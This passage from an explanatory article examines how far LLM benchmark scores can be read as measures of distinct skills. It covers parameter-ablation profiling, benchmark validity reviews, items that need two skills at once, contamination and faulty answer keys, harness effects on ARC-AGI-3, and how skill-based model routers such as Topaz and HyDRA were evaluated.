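If the second version predicts no better than the first, the skills add nothing for these models. If the third does much better than the second, the profile probably has weights or zeros in the wrong places. Two named factors that correlate at close to 1 are good candidates for merging. Zhang and colleagues' method is close to the second version, since their labels determine which of the 35 mathematical abilities can affect an item and the models' answers determine the rest.

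### Disabling one ability at a time

Correlations only show how skills vary among models that happen to exist. An experiment can change one ability and see which scores fall. This is what Kim and colleagues attempted in *Benchmark Profiling*, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. It took four steps:

1. **Write questions for each ability.** OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recalling details from a passage. Ten volunteers, who were postgraduates or early-career researchers, matched a sample of the questions to the intended abilities 92.2% of the time.
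2. **Find the important parameters.** The team trained a copy of the model on one ability's questions to measure how sensitive its error was to each parameter. They then discarded the copy.
3. **Disable them.** They set the most important 1.024% to zero in the original model, considering only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They did this for one ability at a time, which gave ten damaged versions of the model.
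4. **Run the benchmarks.** They compared each damaged version with the original.

The importance of parameter $\theta_j$ for ability $a$ is

$$I_j^a = \left|\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|$$

where $L_a$ is the model's error on the questions for that ability. The derivative shows how fast the error changes as the parameter changes, so multiplying it by the parameter's value gives a rough estimate of the effect of setting the parameter to zero.

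The team had to limit the damage to the feed-forward layers. When they also disabled parameters in the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77% to about 10% and its answers became repetitive nonsense. When they disabled only feed-forward parameters, the model still wrote fluently but made more mistakes. In one problem, someone walks for five minutes of every hour over five eight-hour working days, and the model has to find the total time. The original model correctly answered 200 minutes, and a damaged version answered 12,000.

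The team call the impact formula given earlier the Ability Impact Score (AIS). On GSM8K, where the chance of guessing correctly is about zero, disabling recall from a passage lowered Llama's accuracy from .773 to .735, so

$$\text{AIS} = \frac{.773 - .735}{.773 - 0} = .049$$

The weak effect of quantitative reasoning on GSM8K is part of a wider pattern, in which the ability in a benchmark's name or purpose often isn't the one that matters most. These are the published scores for Llama:

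| Benchmark | Ability one might expect | Its score and rank out of ten | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | .060, tied 6th | Long-term knowledge, .091 |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | .019, 5th | Common sense and temporal reasoning, .033 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | .026, tied last | Inductive reasoning, .064 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | Long-term knowledge | .086, 4th | Spatial reasoning, .094 |
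| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | .068, 2nd | Quantitative reasoning, .069 |

If these scores are right, a rater who works from names and descriptions will often get the largest weight wrong. But the scores are open to doubt, partly because many of the differences are small. On LogiQA, for example, the gap between first and fifth place is at most about one percentage point of accuracy.

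For quantitative reasoning on GSM8K, the calculation above gives .049, but the paper's table has .072. The mismatch is larger on NQ-Open, where the accuracies give .33 for the same ability and the table has .09. Within each benchmark, the published scores for recall and quantitative reasoning are off by about the same factor, so it may still be reasonable to compare abilities within a benchmark, but not to compare benchmarks. This undermines the finding that programming tests depend on a broader range of skills than the others, because that finding rests partly on their larger scores. The recalculated .33 for NQ-Open would match the highest score on HumanEval, one of the two programming tests.

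Disabling long-term knowledge or the understanding of relationships also seemed to improve accuracy on LogiQA. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge can lead a model away from the premises, and they write that accuracy rose by 1–2 percentage points. But the largest effect in their table, −0.0098, corresponds to at most 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

They also report that the three models have broadly consistent profiles. They rescaled each profile to run from 0 to 1 and measured similarity with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 1 means identical. The average was .64. However, two profiles with the same ten scores in exactly opposite orders can also get .64. This happens when the scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and each profile is converted to shares that add up to 1 before the formula is applied. The average is therefore little evidence that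 a profile measured on one model would apply to another.

The most basic objection is that abilities may share parameters. The questions for every ability are in English and have four options, so some of the parameters that matter for deduction probably also matter for reading a question or choosing an answer. Disabling them could lower a benchmark score without any loss of deductive ability. Kim and colleagues accept some overlap, since human abilities overlap too. They say each set of questions only has to relate most strongly to its own ability.

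The team could test this by having each damaged model answer the questions for all ten abilities. The largest loss should be on the ability that the team meant to disable. As a control, the team could also disable the same number of randomly chosen parameters, because any damage may hurt a difficult benchmark more than an easy one. The team could also count how many parameters the ten sets have in common. If the sets for deduction and quantitative reasoning were mostly the same, the experiment couldn't show which of the two abilities a benchmark needs.

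## When a benchmark score can be read as a measure of a skill

Topaz converts Mistral Small 3.1's answers on GPQA Diamond into a score of 44.19%, combines that score with others into a logic score of .578, and uses the logic score in deciding which support tasks to give Mistral. Each step can fail even if the others are sound, and a skill profile helps only with the second step.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) similarly breaks a benchmark down into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, a task, a metric and a claim about what the results mean. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the reference, and the claim is whatever the GSM8K paper concludes about models' reasoning. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences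 between 2018 and 2024. The table shows how often the benchmarks came with some of the evidence each step needs.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Benchmarks with some of it |
|---|---|---|
| From items to score | Correct reference answers, a fair scoring rule, a stated test setup, margins of error | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| From score to skill | A definition of the skill, representative items, checks for other causes | 78.2% defined what they measured, and 53.4% gave evidence of validity |
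| From skill to performance elsewhere | Results on realistic tasks | 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting |

These percentages are approximate. When second reviewers read 46 of the papers, they agreed only moderately with the first reviewers (.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

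A definition doesn't help much if people disagree about the concept, and 47.8% of the definitions were of contested concepts. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, what was measured was treated as a composite of several abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately where possible. A skill profile is an attempt to recover the parts afterwards from a single total, which is much harder.

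The evidence needed to interpret a benchmark score depends on the claim being made. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K, also present it as a probe of reasoning, but say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic. For that broader claim, Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem demands, as Zhou and colleagues did for other benchmarks. Cobbe and colleagues also gave their own model a calculator, so its score isn't comparable with that of a model that had to do the arithmetic itself.

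Even when a test measures its skill well, its scores may not predict how a model does in a particular use. AIME problems use numbers that people can handle without a calculator, so Bean and colleagues warn that AIME scores wouldn't predict how models do with larger numbers. AIME 2024 has 30% of the weight in Topaz's mathematics score, which Topaz uses to choose a model for calculating refunds, though real refunds often involve amounts that are harder to work out by hand.

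### Two models with the same total

Suppose half the items on a test need only facts and the other half need only logic. If one model gets 100% of the facts items and 60% of the logic items right, and another gets 60% of the facts items and 100% of the logic items right, both score 80% overall.

If a builder weights the test as .5 facts and .5 logic, Topaz's formula counts the same 80% towards both skills for both models. Changing the weights to .9 and .1 doesn't separate the models, because the formula still multiplies the same total for each. Whatever the weights, their skill scores can differ only if the models score differently on another benchmark.

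The problem is that the total gives one equation for two unknowns:

$$.5F + .5L = 80$$

Here $F$ and $L$ are the percentages for facts and logic. Any pair from (60, 100) to (100, 60) that averages 80 is consistent with the score. Even a perfectly accurate profile supplies only the two coefficients.

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a model can get the same score on two benchmarks with very different items. Equal scores therefore don't show that two models have the same strengths, or that two benchmarks measure the same thing.

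The solution is to score the two parts separately and treat them as two benchmarks, each with a weight of 1 on its own skill. This requires item labels, each model's answers and enough items in each part. If 40 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions were mainly mathematical, the score of a model that got half of them right would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a gap between scores of 100 and 60, but not a gap of five points.

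### When an item needs two skills

Splitting a test works only if each item depends on one skill. Many items need two at once, such as a physics question that requires both a formula and a chain of deductions. Suppose a model succeeds at each skill 80% of the time, independently. Its score then depends on how the items combine the skills:

| What the items require | Calculation | Expected score |
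|---|---|---|
| Half need one skill, half need the other | (.80 + .80)/2 | .80 |
| Every item needs both | .80 × .80 | .64 |
| Either skill is enough | 1 − .20 × .20 | .96 |

The last row could describe a chemistry question that a model can answer either by remembering the result or by working it out. A weighted average gives .80 in all three cases.

When items require both skills, averaging the two skill scores can also rank models in the wrong order. A model with .80 on both skills averages .80 and succeeds on 64% of the items. A model with 1.00 and .62 averages .81 but succeeds on 62%.

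No fixed weight describes items that need both skills, because how much one skill adds to the score depends on the other. If a model scores .80 on facts, raising its logic score from .80 to .90 adds .08 to its score on these items. If it scores only .30 on facts, the same improvement adds .03. Averaging the logarithms of the skill scores would solve this if every item needed both skills, but most benchmarks probably mix these items with others.

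The 64% figure is also correct only if failures of the two skills are independent. Success would be 80% if the failures always happened on the same items and 60% if they never did.

Topaz and HyDRA are inconsistent about whether one skill can compensate for another. They calculate a model's skill scores from benchmark totals, in which strong factual knowledge can hide weak logic. But when they match a model to a job, they give no credit for skill beyond what the job requires, so a surplus in one skill can't offset a deficit in another.

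Even then, neither system treats any skill as strictly necessary. Okamoto and colleagues add up the credit for each skill and say the sum represents "expected output quality". Mathematics has .40 of the weight for calculating a refund, so a model that couldn't do any mathematics could still have an expected quality of up to .60, although it would get nearly every refund wrong. Garg and colleagues add up weighted deficits, so a large deficit in one skill counts the same as several small ones.

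With item labels and models' answers, a builder can check which rule for combining skills fits the data. If a model gets 80% of the facts-only items and 80% of the logic-only items right, it should get near 64% of the items that need both, if both skills are necessary. This comparison is of little use unless the single-skill items are about as hard as the corresponding parts of the combined items.

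A builder can also supply one of the skills, for example by adding the relevant facts to each question. If missing knowledge caused the other failures, this should raise the score from 64% to about 80%. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend testing world knowledge separately and adjusting the scores when a benchmark needs that knowledge but isn't meant to measure it.

### Leaked answers, faulty items and guesses

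If a benchmark item was in a model's training data, the model may have memorized the answer. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a benchmark without memorization but has memorized a random quarter of the items. Its expected score is .25 + .75 × .60 = .70. The extra ten points would then be counted in its skill profile as logic, factual knowledge or any other skills the benchmark is supposed to require.

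In Topaz, an increase of .10 in a model's normalized GPQA Diamond score adds .017 to its logic score, which is more than the .014 difference in logic score between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Even item labels don't correct for an increase that comes from having seen the items, because they describe what an item requires of a model that hasn't seen it.

One way to check for leaked answers is to test models on new questions of the same kind. Models did considerably worse on new questions similar to GSM8K's, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination.

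Another test uses items whose official answer is wrong. A skilled model should usually disagree with a wrong answer, so a model that often agrees may have learned the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports one such case. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers), agreed with 78% of the answers the researchers had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. The cause could be leaked items or excessive tuning to the benchmark, and the answers alone can't show which.

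To find the wrong answers, Land and Bikel used the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They modelled the probability that model $m$ agrees with the official answer to item $i$ as

$$P = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply it separates models. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, so $c_i$ is roughly the chance of a correct guess and $d_i$ is the highest probability that even an extremely able model can reach.

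For a sound item, $d_i$ should be close to 1. The researchers fitted each item once with $d_i$ set to 1 and once with it set to 0. If 0 fits better, more able models are less likely to agree with the official answer, which suggests the answer is wrong. This happened for 874 of 19,164 items. GPT-5.4, after combining the opinions of several strong models, judged that 81% of these items had a wrong answer or no single best one, and that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong answer. These judgements aren't a human check. GPQA Diamond was among the seven benchmarks, but for this comparison the researchers assumed its answers were right.

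Some errors came from older datasets, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, whose questions later benchmarks reused. Two benchmarks can therefore give similar results for a model partly because they contain the same errors.

Searching for unusual patterns is less conclusive when a benchmark mixes skills. Hu and colleagues had six models answer each item 20 times and flagged items on which weaker models did better than stronger ones by more than chance would explain. They repeated this with three groups of models:

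| Benchmark | Items flagged |
|---|---|
| GPQA | 48–58% |
| MMLU | 27–32% |
| GSM8K | 4–28% |
| MATH | 4–8% |

Hu and colleagues say that a flag is only a reason to look at an item again, so the flags do not show that half of GPQA is broken. A model that is weaker overall but better at chemistry would cause flags on good chemistry questions. A weak model that favours option B would cause them on good questions where B is correct. The wide range for GSM8K also shows how much the result depends on the models used.

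Guessing is easier to correct for, but it affects each benchmark differently. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers on each of three benchmarks and guesses the rest at random. It would score 47.5% on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and 37% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. On AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, it would score about 30%. Someone building a skill profile without correcting for guessing would conclude that the model is best at whatever GPQA Diamond measures.

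### The setup is part of the test

ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal, and scores them on how efficiently they play compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November 2026 in its *Results*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score came from a setup adapted to the model's provider. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

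The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the previous version of Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
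|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning effort raised the score by 24 points with the standard setup but made almost no difference with the adapted one. Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The standard setup therefore seems to test how well a model can work out the game again from its own notes, as well as explore and plan.

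A rater who read only the description of ARC-AGI-3 would probably give most of the weight to exploration and planning, which would fit the adapted setup better than the other one. Someone building a skill profile should rate the two setups as separate benchmarks.

Which score to use depends on the application. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for retaining reasoning because ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex, do so. Retaining reasoning and condensing long conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize chose a generic setup to make comparisons fairer and weaknesses easier to see. A developer whose software keeps the model's reasoning between steps should use the score from OpenAI's setup, while one whose software passes on only written notes should use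 the score from the generic setup.

Mixing scores from the adapted and standard setups is harder to defend. TNW points out that a widely quoted comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which is still a large increase. A builder who took the 99.9% and 7.8% scores from the same leaderboard would treat the other 37 points, which come from the change in setup, as a gain in skill.

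### Scores near the ceiling

Of the 24 skill scores that Topaz gives its three strongest models, 22 are above .95. The exceptions are GPT-5.2's scores for tool use (.849) and instruction following (.903). The scores are relative to the best result on each benchmark, so a high score doesn't mean that a model solved nearly every problem. Even the best model on SWE-bench Verified failed a quarter of them. Blurring between skills and the scaling of arena ratings also make the scores more similar.

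On some benchmarks, however, the models really are near the maximum score. The best score on MATH-500 is 96.4%, or 482 of 500 problems. A model at 95% would have solved seven fewer, a difference well within the margin of error for comparing two models. Scores this close can show that both models are good at this kind of mathematics, but not which is better or how either would do on harder problems.

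Items that every model answers the same way can't help rank the models. Land and Bikel left out 1,685 such items, or 8% of their total. Most of the omitted items were ones that every model got right.

### What success in use can prove

If a router saves money without reducing quality, the profiles it uses might seem to be right. There is no such result for Topaz yet, because Okamoto and colleagues didn't grade the models' work in the customer-support workflow. Their quality figures can't replace grading, because Topaz calculates them from the same profiles.

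In the case study, one of Topaz's explanations makes a close decision sound clear and gives a reason that Topaz's own scores contradict. With cost ignored, Topaz assigns technical diagnosis to Claude Opus 4.5, citing its "superior logical reasoning and tool-use capabilities". But Claude's logic score is .966, lower than Gemini 3 Pro's .988 and GPT-5.2's .974. Claude won only because of tool use, and its overall match with the task was .711 to the runner-up's .709. About two more points for Gemini on BFCL, the function-calling test, would have reversed the choice.

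To test the profiles, the team could run all five models on each of the six subtasks for 100 support tickets and have people grade the 3,000 results without knowing which model produced them. If Topaz's match scores predicted the grades better than the models' average benchmark scores did, the profiles would add useful information.

HyDRA has much more evidence behind it. Garg and colleagues tested it on three coding benchmarks with a pool of four models. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the number of problems HyDRA solved, as a percentage of the number a perfect router would solve. The second is the saving compared with always using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

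| Benchmark | Always GPT-5.3 Codex | HyDRA, cautious setting | HyDRA, economical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 86.4%, 57.3% | 87.8%, 19.6% | 86.6%, 58.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 89.6%, 61.8% | 87.4%, 30.2% | 84.4%, 70.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 78.6%, 44.9% | 83.0%, 6.0% | 78.9%, 47.0% |

On SWE-Bench Verified and BigCodeBench, HyDRA's economical setting is only slightly better than using GPT-5.3 Codex for everything. On LiveCodeBench, Codex alone solves more problems than the cautious setting and saves twice as much. So these tests are weak evidence that matching skills to problems helps. On real Copilot requests, HyDRA trades some quality for larger savings. It reaches 80.6% of a perfect router's quality and saves 37.5%, compared with 83.4% and 9.9% for Codex alone.

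The coding tests also aren't independent of the profiles, because the models' skill scores come largely from the same three benchmarks. Garg and colleagues do point out that the network that processes requests was not trained on them. Still, if the skill scores help HyDRA choose models for SWE-Bench Verified, this may only show that past results on a benchmark predict later results on it.

The large live trial, which compared HyDRA with Copilot's previous router over 14 days, avoids this problem. Errors per turn fell by 17.7% and the median time to complete a response fell by 6.4%, with no significant loss of quality. This is good evidence that HyDRA was a safe replacement. Total costs stayed about the same because people made more requests.

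None of these results isolates the effect of the benchmark weights, because the new router differed from the old one in its network, skills, matching rule and model scores. A router could also reduce errors and waiting times by choosing faster and more reliable models, even if its skill weights were wrong.

HyDRA succeeds as a router even though its tool-use estimates agree with human ratings no better than chance. A router's success is therefore not evidence that each of its components is accurate.

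A more direct test would keep everything else in the router the same and change only the benchmark weights. It could compare four versions:

- the published weights
- equal weights on every skill
- the published weights, shuffled among the skills
- one overall score for each model

The team could run this comparison without new model calls because it already has every model's result on each of the 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified. A fairer test would use problems that didn't contribute to the models' skill scores. If the published weights did no better than the shuffled ones, the router might still be useful, but its skill names would have little to do with its success.

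### Which claims the evidence supports

The table shows what a builder can claim from a profile alone, with item labels added, and with both item labels and response data (a record of which items each model got right).

| Claim | Profile alone | With item labels | With labels and response data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater judged logic to be the main skill in this benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| About a third of the items need mathematics | No | Yes, if independent raters agree | Yes, if independent raters agree |
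| No item needs tool use | No | Yes, if raters checked every item | Yes, if raters checked every item |
| Two models with the same total have different strengths | No | No | Yes, if each skill has enough items |
| Logic and mathematics are separate skills in these models | No | No | Yes, if separate scores predict new answers better than one score |
| Weak logic caused a model's low score | No | No | Only with further tests, such as supplying the missing facts |
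| A model will handle a company's support tickets well | No | No | Only with graded results on such tickets |
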